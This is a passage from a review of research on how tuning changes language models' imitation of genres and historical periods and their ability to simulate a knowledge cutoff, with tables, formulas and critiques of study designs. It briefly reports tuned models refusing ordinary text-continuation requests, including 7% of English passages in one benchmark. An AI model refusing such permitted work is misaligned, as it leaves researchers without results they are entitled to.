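That long prompt described the assistant but didn't ask for a continuation, so the researchers added the request after each passage. When they put it before the passage instead, the model refused often and produced about half as much text. The experiment thus changed the position of the request as well as the description of the assistant. Even with the better position, the model refused 7% of the English passages, compared with none under the short request at the same temperature. Anyone testing a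 model through a chat product should expect its hidden system prompt to affect the result, possibly by more than the genre cue does. (A later section takes up what happens inside the model.)

#### Temperature and language

Temperature had no systematic effect on the six dimensions, and most models had similar profiles at temperatures 0 and 1. One exception was the raw-text version of GPT-3.5, which did very well at 1 but came second to last at 0.

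Czech proved much harder than English. The researchers used 676 texts and a Czech version of Biber's method with 137 features and eight dimensions. The best overall score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. More texts and dimensions would raise a Czech score by about a third for shifts of the same size, far too little to explain the gap between the best models in each language. Llama 3.1 produced no usable Czech in either version, and davinci-002 often wrote something like nonsense poetry, so the benchmark can't show how tuning affects genre in Czech.

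### The same comparison on more texts

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues used a similar design with shorter continuations in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024). According to CMU Statistics' *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*, their collection has 2,000 texts of each of six types: academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and television and film scripts. The models received about 500 words of each text and wrote roughly the next 500.

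The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and added GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which exist only in tuned form. They counted 66 of Biber's features without combining them into dimensions.

The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations at one and a half to two times the human rate. GPT-4o used passives that don't name an agent ("the model was fitted") about half as often as people did. In each case, the base models' rates were closer to human rates. These findings agree with the benchmark, because nominalisations are typical of explicit reference and passives are typical of abstract prose.

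Model size made little difference. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a text was written by a person or by one of six models, and if so, which model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mostly erred by confusing the larger and smaller versions of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2% of the models' texts for human ones.

Some words and phrases also appear far more often than any genre would require. Tuned GPT-4o models used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" at more than 100 times the human rate. In the continuations that Milička and colleagues collected, "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words, mostly in the output of tuned models from several companies, and never in the human texts. These words and phrases are part of a default style that persisted despite the genre cue.

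The design has the same confound as the benchmark. Tuned models were told to match the "style, tone, and diction" of the passage and to write exactly 500 words, while base models just continued it. The instruction brought in the assistant persona, though its request for a matching style might be expected to help the tuned models. Because both studies have this confound, they can't be treated as independent checks on this point.

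The sample may also be biased, because the researchers dropped a text for all six models if any of them refused or wrote fewer than 100 words. This left 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. If models refused violent fiction more often than academic articles, for example, the remaining texts would under-represent the genre where a tuned model's style might have changed most.

### Naming the genre instead of showing it

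Nieth and colleagues argue that continuing a human text mainly tests what a model learned before tuning, because the passage already contains the patterns of the register. They tested whether a model could work out suitable language for a situation from a description of it. For news, they told the model in the system prompt that it was a writer for a British newspaper, and gave a one-sentence summary of the story in the user message. The other registers were spoken conversation, introductions to academic papers, wikiHow instructions and short stories.

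Their terms can be confusing because they call a continued sample "explicit" conditioning and a description "implicit" conditioning, even though the description is what openly names the genre.

They tested seven tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, with 600 texts per model in each register. Instead of comparing averages, they measured the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares whole collections. It starts from the similarity of two texts in the 67 features, which is 1 if their rates are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. With an average taken over all pairs in each case,

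MMD² = similarity among human texts + similarity among model texts − 2 × similarity between human and model texts

Suppose these averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.20. If the model's texts had the same distribution as the human ones, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0. MMD² can therefore detect a model whose texts match the human ones on average but are all written in the same way.

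To find the noise floor, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same register and computed the same measure. The upper limit was about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models were further than that from human writing in all five registers.

The ranking of models changed with the register. A Qwen model came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and instructions. A simple classifier could separate human texts from model texts with 92.0% accuracy for instructions and 98.8% for conversation. The models' conversations were less involved than real ones, so the models erred in the same direction as most models in the benchmark.

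Nearly all the models used too many participial clauses, nominalisations and descriptive adjectives, whatever kind of text they were writing. Given a story prompt about a Jeep in a rooftop office, for example, Gemma 3 12B used ten adjectives before nouns in a passage where the human writer used two.

#### How far examples and rewording helped

Adding one to three human examples of the register usually made only a small difference, and no model reached the human range. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which improved greatly on stories and news. In conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three.

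The researchers also rewrote the conversation prompt four times, changing its order, tone and wording. The distances changed somewhat, but the models kept the same ranking. This is good evidence that the failure in conversation doesn't come from one particular prompt. They didn't repeat the check for the other registers.

However, the prompts contained more than genre labels. For an academic introduction, the model received the paper's abstract, which is itself academic prose, but for a conversation it received only facts about the speakers and the setting. Relative to the floor, the models were furthest from human writing in conversation, perhaps partly because they had no spoken language to imitate. A stricter test would give the model a neutral list of facts for every register.

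Nieth and colleagues didn't test base models, because these tend not to follow instructions. They suspect that instruction tuning contributes to the gap, and point out that Apertus, with about 4 million tuning examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3 70B, with over 10 million, in every register except conversation. This is weak evidence about tuning, because the two models also differ in their original training data and methods. The study also didn't include wrong labels, so it measures fidelity but not sensitivity.

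### Two generations of models writing news

News reports have changed little in recent years, unlike the models that imitate them. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs by two generations of models. The older models were base models from 2023, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, and the newer ones were tuned models, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Each model received a headline and the first three words of the real paragraph.

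| Source | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Sentence fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2 to 19.4 | 35% to 39% | 10% to 13% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 25.6 to 29.9 | 1% to 4% | 2% |

The newer models almost stopped writing short sentences. Gude and colleagues also used a detailed computer grammar of English to measure how evenly each source spread its sentences over the available constructions. They used the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each construction. Four equally common constructions give 1.39, while a source that uses one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each scores 0.59.

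People used the most varied constructions, and the newer models used the least varied. The older models used more varied types of word, classified by grammatical behaviour, than people did, and the newer models were again the least varied. Journalists used more proper names, measurements and reporting verbs like "said". The newer models tended to use common nouns with adjectives, and GPT-4o used very few quotations.

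The newer models' longer sentences may not mean that tuned models have lost the conventions of news, because the prompts also differed. The older models completed the text, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. A writer who has to fit a story into two or three sentences will tend to make them long. The closest comparison is between two versions of Mistral 7B. The base version averaged 18.4 tokens per sentence and the later tuned version averaged 25.9, but their prompts differed too.

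The news reports may also lack names and quotations because the model avoids making things up. A headline contains few facts, so a model has to invent the rest or leave it out. Gude and colleagues suggest that developers have trained newer models to avoid false statements, which would make those models less likely to invent details. Such a model might be able to imitate a news report and still not make up a spokesman. Milička and colleagues told their tuned models that accuracy didn't matter, and Nieth and colleagues allowed theirs to add names and facts. Running the news test with and without such permission would show how much of the difference comes from avoiding invention.

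### Separating the label from the sample

| Study | Cue for base models | Cue for tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Milička and colleagues | Sample | Sample, with a request to continue in its style |
| Reinhart and colleagues | Sample | Sample, with a request to continue in its style |
| Nieth and colleagues | Not tested | Label and description, with up to three samples |
| Gude and colleagues | Headline and three words | Label, headline and three words |

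A tester can combine labels and samples, including pairs that conflict, to find out whether tuning weakens the response to labels, to samples or to both, which none of these designs can show. For example, a passage from a letter or a news report might appear under the heading "Private letter" or "News report". The figures in this invented example are a model's average scores on the first dimension.

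| | Headed "News report" | Headed "Private letter" |
|---|---|---|
| News passage | −12 | −6 |
| Letter passage | 8 | 14 |

Changing the label moves the score by 6 points, whichever passage is present, and changing the passage moves it by 20. If the same model's score after tuning moved by 6 points for the label but only 8 for the passage, tuning would have weakened its response to the passage but not to the label.

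Testers should give both versions each combination as raw text, then test the tuned version again in its chat template, with and without a request to continue the text. The letters and news reports should come from the same years, since a genre label can also suggest a period.

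## Testing whether a date changes the style

Tuned models have become much better at writing in the style of a stated year. In 2025, researchers told GPT-4o that a passage came from a 1913 book and asked it to continue. The results most often read like twenty-first-century prose. By September 2026, the newest models' imitations of writing from 1831 to 1930 sounded only a few years too late on average, though they were still recognisable as pastiche. Nearly all these tests don't compare the tuned model with a base model. The main exception is Talkie, a model trained only on old text, but its developers tuned it in an unusual way.

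### Comparing apparent dates

The basic test has five steps:

1. Choose books from a narrow range of years, avoiding any that the model is likely to have memorised.
2. Take a passage from each book and set aside the real text that follows it.
3. Give the model the passage, state the year of the book, and ask for a continuation.
4. Run a *date judge*, a classifier that estimates when a text dates from, on the continuations and on the real text.
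5. Compare the two sets of estimates.

The judge also has to date real text because it makes mistakes. If its estimates for real passages from 1913 range from 1890 to 1940, its estimates for good imitations should have the same range.

A date judge is usually a small language model that researchers have retrained to output a date instead of more text. They train it on passages with known publication dates and adjust its weights when its estimates are wrong. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained theirs on part of the Corpus of Historical American English, which covers 1810 to 2009.

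Vocabulary and sentence structure are usually enough to date a passage roughly, so a judge can do this without learning what people believed at the time. If a model explained in flawless Edwardian prose that a poor diet causes the disease beri-beri, a date judge would probably still place the passage near 1913, even though writers of the period often blamed a fungus.

### GPT-4o and a book from 1913

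Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens used passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. They showed GPT-4o either one or twenty examples of period prose, told it the year of the book, and asked it to continue the passage in the same style for at least 200 words. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-1914, a small model (774 million parameters) that they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. They also compared it with a version of GPT-4o-mini that they fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914, each paired with its real continuation.

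| Model | Divergence from real text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

These figures are Jensen-Shannon divergences between the judge's date estimates for the model's text and for the real text. The estimates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century, and extra examples didn't help. The difference between the last two rows probably means little, since the study gives no noise floor and GPT-1914 was also trained on books up to 25 years older than the oldest test passages.

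One passage, on early cinema, ends with a promise to discuss "cold light" in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o continued that cold light had "revolutionized" the field, then discussed wildlife and candid photography. GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and gelatine plates, which sounds right for the period, but it also said the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

The study always supplied the date and the period prose together, and never tried a wrong date. It therefore measures fidelity but not sensitivity.

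#### Asking readers to find the real passage

For a harder test, the same researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One describes Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another, from 1913, imagines a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. For each passage, they wrote a question that it would answer, then put the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. They trained each fine-tuned version on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on questions from the rest.

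Three experts first judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 80% of those from the fine-tuned models, 64% from GPT-4o and 48% from GPT-4o-mini. The experts found this difficult, and often had to look up what people knew in 1914 or decide how ethnocentric an answer should be. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.554 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also didn't rate any real passages, so we don't know how often they would have rejected authentic prose.

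The second test solved that problem. New experts saw four unlabelled answers to a question and tried to pick out the one that was the real passage.

| Source | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real passage | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

Guessing would give each source 25%. The fine-tuned models fooled the experts fairly often, but the experts still chose the real passage almost twice as often. A near-perfect score from a date judge evidently doesn't guarantee a convincing imitation. (The judge and the experts didn't assess quite the same models, because the versions in the reading test had learned from only about 200 passages each.)

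Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers included a disclaimer that nobody in 1914 would have written, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. The plausibility ratings did not account for these disclaimers, so they probably overstate how well the models did. The disclaimers are also a sign of the assistant persona, which a later section discusses.

### A benchmark covering a century

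*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The answers come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors and checked for memorisation by deleting obscure names from passages in 16 of the books. Four models made 240 attempts to restore the names, and every attempt failed.

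Every question comes with a *metadata frame*, which states a date and usually the genre and something about the author. One frame describes a history of education in India, published in 1922 by Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian. The question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official who promoted English-language teaching, was to the emergence of Western education there. In the real answer, Basu credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. One wrong answer comes from a British government commission of 1882, which credits Macaulay with winning the argument for English. That passage is also authentic colonial-era prose, so a judge that looked only for modern style would have little reason to reject it. It is wrong because it expresses the government's view instead of Basu's.

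In 359 of the questions, the model supplies a missing sentence or phrase, and in 273 it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 test knowledge and reasoning, and include some that nobody could have answered at the time.

#### Scoring the style

The benchmark's date judge was trained on 66,000 passages, with 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. It spreads its prediction over 36 ten-year bins. For a passage from 1883, the training target is a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of 15 years, so a prediction that is one bin off is penalised much less than one that is ten bins off. No author appears in both the training and test data. On a single passage from the period, the judge's error averages 16.7 years, on a measure that also penalises vague predictions.

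To allow for this, the researchers compare each answer with real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. Suppose the target is 1880 and the judge dates the answer to 1907, which is 27 years too late. If the judge's estimates for 70% of the matching real passages are less than 27 years too late, the answer is at the 70th percentile. A perfect imitator's answers would have percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100.

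Let W be the average gap between the model's percentiles, sorted and written as fractions, and an even spread. Let W₀ be the same figure for real passages, which is slightly above zero by chance. The score for *date fidelity* is

100 × [1 − (W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀)]

with W − W₀ counted as zero if it is negative. If every answer sounds more modern than all its matching passages, W is 0.5 and the score is 0. If every answer lands exactly in the middle, W is 0.25 and the score is only about 50, because real writers vary.

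A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the date. A model that wrote generic 1880s prose for every question would sound too modern for 1831 and too old for 1930, so its percentiles would cluster at both extremes. But if the two kinds of error balanced, W couldn't exceed 0.25, and the score couldn't fall much below 50.

The judge can detect differences that most readers would miss. In an 1888 medical textbook, the heartbeat is the "real cause" of the flow of blood, while in a modern model's text it is the "primary driver". Both phrases use words that existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. "Primary driver" also leaves room for other causes, so the phrases differ in meaning as well as style.

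A second classifier estimates whether a text is human writing from the period or a language model's imitation. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues advise against relying much on its scores because fine-tuning raises them easily.

#### Scoring the substance

For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the real one, with neither labelled. The model passes if Claude rates its answer at least as good. When the researchers tested this method on answers they knew to be right or wrong, the error rates were below 5%.

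The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for new writing, need a graduated scale. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the real and wrong answers to a question in pairs and chooses the one that better fits the context. A *Bradley-Terry model*, which works like a chess rating, then gives each answer a strength θ, so that

probability that answer i beats answer j = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The model's answer goes through the same comparisons and gets its own strength. Another formula converts that strength into a score, set so that real answers average 90 out of 100.

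In one question, a US Army engineer in 1861 considers whether rifled guns will replace the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns. The two real answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. A good imitation by Claude Opus 5 has 1.34, almost the same as the weaker real answer, and a poorer one by a Gemini model has −1.61. Real passages from 1873 and 1864, written in other contexts, have −2.33 and −3.12. GPT-4o's answer has −1.65, for a score of about 16. GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further", which is too confident about the outcome.

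The researchers also asked six people to choose between pairs of answers. Their choices matched the automated scale 69% of the time, about as often as they matched each other's (67%). When one model leads another by ten points, a reader will prefer its answer about 55% of the time.

### How well recent models do

The "years too late" column gives the average difference between the apparent date and the target. All the other scores are out of 100.

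| Model | Missing text | New writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 |
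| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o missed the target by 79 years on average, which agrees with the 2025 study. Newer models did far better on the same questions, so the improvement did not come from easier tests. Their results also show that a model can still follow a date after post-training. The table has no Anthropic models because the judges were versions of Claude.

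The last column can make a model look more precise than it is. *Chronologic* says the judge usually places GPT-6 Astra's answers within four years of the target, but the 4.0 is an average in which early and late errors cancel out. The date-fidelity score of 99.3 is better evidence of precision because it also depends on how the errors are distributed.

New writing is still the weakest area, scoring about 72, while real answers average 90. The newest models tend to exaggerate the differences between past and present. In their nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are excessively pious. This is caricature in the sense defined earlier, and a date judge won't necessarily penalise it. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, compares what a modern model typically writes when prompted to costume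 drama, with a historical style but contemporary assumptions.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers drawn from period books made the apparent dates of its writing nearly perfect. Its score for new writing rose by ten points, slightly less than the 11 that the researchers treat as significant. But its score for missing text fell by 27 points, so the model gained period style while getting worse at other tasks. In historical linguistics, *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on period text separated historical periods better than fine-tuned modern models.

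### Changing the frame

To test whether the frames had any effect, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues shuffled them, so that GPT-5.4 answered each question with the wrong frame. Its score fell by 14 points for new writing, 7 for knowledge and 6 for missing text, so the model was clearly using the frames. But shuffling changes the author and genre as well as the date. Changing only the year in Basu's frame, for example from 1922 to 1882, would show what the date alone contributes.

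Date fidelity fell only from 94.2 to 91.0 with the wrong frames. The paper doesn't specify whether the answers should have matched the date in the wrong frame or the question's original date. In the first case, the model followed a false date nearly as well as a true one. In the second, it must have relied on clues in the question and largely ignored the frame.

A date can also appear to have no effect because real writing hardly changed between the years in the test. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, asked GPT-5 for 1,400 opening chapters of novels that might win a literary prize. For 1,200 of them, he told it to write as if in a given year between 2005 and 2016. For the other 200, he gave no year. He then used an embedding to measure how similar the chapters were, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity was 0.580 between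 two dated chapters, 0.581 between two undated chapters, and 0.580 between a dated and an undated chapter.

The year made no measurable difference, but the test could hardly have detected one. When Wilkens split real prize-nominated novels at 2011, the similarity between the two periods differed by no more than 0.004 from the similarity within each period. His prompts also included invented author biographies, written as if the current year were 2010, so even the undated chapters had a period cue. He also grouped all the dated chapters together instead of comparing years such as 2005 and 2016.

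### Why models trained on old text lead on one measure and lose on the other

Free generation shows whether a model can produce one acceptable answer. *Chronologic* also scores models by *answer likelihood*, which is whether the model gives the real answer a higher probability per token than the wrong ones. This version of the test requires access to a model's probabilities, so it doesn't include the leading commercial models.

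Talkie 1930 did best of the seven models that took the test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes this 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It also describes a twin with the same design, trained on modern web pages with the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model ranked a real answer first.

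| Model | Missing text | New writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Questions have between three and seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed 12.5% to 25% of the time on average. Some modern models did worse. Many of the wrong answers are in modern prose, and a model trained on modern text assigns these a higher probability than the real answer, even if their content is wrong. The difference in style instead helps Talkie, which was trained on old books. Its twin differs only in training text, so most of Talkie's lead over it must come from those books. Qwen 2.5 7B improved greatly on missing text after further training on just 119 period volumes, which also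 suggests that familiarity with the style accounts for much of the score.

A model can do well on this measure without writing anything. Free generation requires it to interpret a complicated request, follow the constraints and compose a coherent passage. The instruction-tuned version of Talkie ranked the real answer first on 37.4% of the missing-text questions but scored only 6.3 when it had to write the text itself. A large reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it answers, so it can recall information about the period and discard phrases that sound too modern. It can therefore produce one good answer even if its probabilities for other possible text are quite wrong for the period.

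Underwood, Qiu and colleagues imagine measuring how the probability of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, nationality or genre in the frame. This could show, for instance, whether fiction treated some behaviour as normal while conduct books still condemned it. The model would need good probabilities, not just the ability to write one convincing passage, and none of the models they tested meets that standard yet.

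### Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one

The researchers also took answers that had scored below half marks and showed each one, next to the real answer, to the model that had written it. The reasoning models chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So they could often recognise a better answer than the one they had produced.

One likely reason is that a model can reject an imitation after spotting a single flaw, but has to get every phrase right to write a convincing one. When judging, it can also compare the imitation with the real passage, which it didn't have while writing. The test used only weak answers, so the rates would probably be lower for a model's better work.

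In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified which two of four sentences about sleeves came from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s. One of the other two was written by a language model, and Claude pointed out that it named no fabric or type of sleeve and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". A fashion column of the time would have told readers what to ask for, such as piqué, nainsook or Valenciennes lace.

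These results differ from those of Dierking and colleagues, who found that recognition and steerability mostly fell together after tuning. If a model can recognise period prose but doesn't write it, a lack of knowledge is probably not the whole problem, and asking the model to criticise and revise its drafts might help.

### What tuning did to Talkie

Talkie has a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and *Chronologic* tested both.

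| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, missing text | 39.5 | 37.4 |
| Likelihood, new writing | 24.9 | 23.8 |
| Likelihood, knowledge | 44.0 | 25.1 |
| Free generation, missing text | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Free generation, new writing | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Free generation, knowledge | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Date fidelity | 54.4 | 87.7 |
| Years too late | 30.2 | 12.6 |

Tuning hardly affected how Talkie ranked passages of period writing by likelihood. The score fell from 24.9 to 23.8, a difference of two or three questions. The knowledge score fell much further, but there was no such fall when the two versions wrote their own answers, so Talkie probably hadn't lost the facts. Many answers to the knowledge questions are very short, such as "Duke of Anjou", and the alternatives include "insufficient information". Learning to converse may have changed the form of answer that Talkie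 scores as likely. The paper doesn't explain the fall, but one way to investigate it would be to score the tuned version with and without its chat format.

In free generation, the tuned version was much better at new writing and closer to the target dates. It may have followed the frames more closely, but its default period may also have become earlier. Its developers began post-training with questions and answers taken from old reference works, including cookbooks, letter-writing guides and an 1859 etiquette manual. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura, 2026), Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, places its chat persona closer to a late Victorian parlour than to the 1920s. When he asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. An earlier default would reduce the average error on this benchmark even if the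 date had no more effect on the model's writing than before.

Breen also found that Talkie's poems sounded more like the 1920s when he worded the request in modern English, and more traditional when he imitated eighteenth-century style, so Talkie responds to some period cues. But the benchmark didn't test either version of Talkie with the shuffled frames, so its results can't show whether tuning made the model more or less sensitive to them.

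The comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole, not the effect of each stage. After training on the reference works, Talkie went through preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers, and then further training on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI system inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period.

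Ordinary tuning could also have a quite different effect, because it uses modern conversations from the start. *A Language Model from 1913* argues that such training brings modern language back into a historical model even without teaching it modern facts. Talkie's developers chose old reference works to prevent this, but an earlier, smaller version still answered in listicles after preference training.

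## Testing whether a date limits the knowledge

A *simulated cutoff* is an instruction to answer as if nothing after a stated date were known. If it worked reliably, forecasting researchers could use it to test models on past events. In published tests, tuned models usually hold back a later fact when asked for it directly, but they do much worse on questions whose answers depend on that fact indirectly. The main tests of simulated cutoffs didn't include base models, so they can't show whether tuning causes the problem.

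### Withholding a fact and reasoning without it

Suppose a tester tells a model that its knowledge ends in 2018, then asks when Tokyo will host the Summer Olympics. The right forecast is 2020, the year planned at the time, even though a pandemic later delayed the Games to 2021.

A model asked about the pandemic itself only has to withhold a fact, by replying that it knows of no such event. To forecast the date of the Olympics, it has to reason as if the pandemic hadn't happened. A model may deny knowing of any pandemic and still say the Olympics will be held in 2021. This leakage is easy to spot here, but in most forecasting questions a leaked answer looks just like a good guess.

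Even an answer of 2020 doesn't prove that the date limited the model's knowledge. The organisers kept the name "Tokyo 2020" for the postponed Games, so a model could take the year from the name. A model that gives 2020 a 60% probability and 2021 a 40% probability could also answer 2020, though a forecaster in 2018 would have had almost no reason to consider 2021. Where a model returns probabilities, the tester should compare those for both years.

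### Facts, word meanings and consequences

The Tokyo question comes from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They built three sets of questions to find out what a simulated cutoff can suppress, and tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

| Set | Questions | Example | Answer expected under the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 675 | Is TikTok accessible in India? (before its 2020 ban) | Yes | 82.5% |
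| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (before the app) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactuals | 689 | When will Tokyo host the Olympics? (before the pandemic) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The averages cover two prompts. Both told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of the year before the cutoff and that it had never learned anything later, and both required an answer with no explanation. The second also allowed the model to think step by step internally, but this probably made little difference because these three models don't write out any reasoning before they answer.

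Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. This table gives the success rates in per cent, with a range where the two prompts produced different rates.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85 | 67 | 70–72 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90 | 57–62 | 48–53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82 | 57–58 | 13–15 |
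| GPT-4o | 86–87 | 69–75 | 14–20 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. R1 scored higher, so V3's low score doesn't reflect a fixed limit in what the base model learned. R1's advantage could come from its different post-training or from working through the question before answering.

#### Why a changed answer is a weak criterion

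For facts and counterfactuals, Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the cutoff instruction changed the model's answer, even if the new answer was wrong. The paper describes two options per question, but its template for writing the counterfactual questions asks for four. With four options, switching from 2021 to 2022 would count as a success. A model that chose at random would change its answer three quarters of the time with four options and half the time with two, so R1's score of about 70% doesn't by itself show that it reasoned from the earlier date. V3 and GPT-4o scored far below both rates, so they clearly stuck to the later answer.

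Like Dierking and colleagues' test of steerability, the criterion does not detect any change that leaves the most likely answer the same. If the cutoff reduced a model's probability for 2021 from 99% to 60%, the result would still count as a failure.

For word meanings, the researchers used an embedding to measure how similar the model's definition was to the old meaning and to the new one. They counted any rise in the old meaning's share of the total similarity as a success. A rise from 0.40 to 0.41 would count, even if the definition still described the app.

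The expected answers need checking too. One published example asks whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community. The expected answer is "yes" for the present day and "no" for a 1970 cutoff, but Greenland left the Community in 1985, so both answers should be "no". Another example, with a 2010 cutoff, asks who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, which later withdrew. But African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until 2011, so a model could know this only by using information from after the cutoff.

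### Asking the model to restate its cutoff

Prompts that make the model write something brief before it answers can reduce leakage. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept the first of the two earlier prompts and tried two additions:

1. *Self-Recall:* the model writes one short sentence stating where its knowledge ends, then answers.
2. *Question-Recall:* the model writes one short sentence about relevant events and their years, or states that it knows of none before the cutoff, then answers.

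They also combined the two and compared them with the common request to think step by step. They counted an answer to a counterfactual question as correct only if it was the one expected under the cutoff. This table gives the percentages.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.6 | 25.1 | 61.2 |
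| With Self-Recall | 53.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The combined prompt improved all three models, but they still got about three or four questions in ten wrong. It barely helped on word meanings, and it slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on facts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score on the counterfactuals. Asai and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning about the Olympics will mention the pandemic, which then makes it hard to answer as if it hadn't happened.

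They also scored the answers by the older criterion, which shows how much that criterion overstates a model's performance. With Self-Recall, GPT-4o changed 77.2% of its answers but gave the expected one only 64.6% of the time, so about one in six of the changed answers was wrong.

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Under the same prompt and the older criterion, GPT-4o scored 56.7% here, against 14.4% in the original study. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, but neither paper explains why the gap is so large. Success rates on this set evidently depend heavily on how the tester selects and presents the questions.

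#### A test that a constant "no" would pass

The same researchers tested whether the distance between the cutoff and the event matters. They chose 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards that the model could date correctly without a cutoff. They then asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event.

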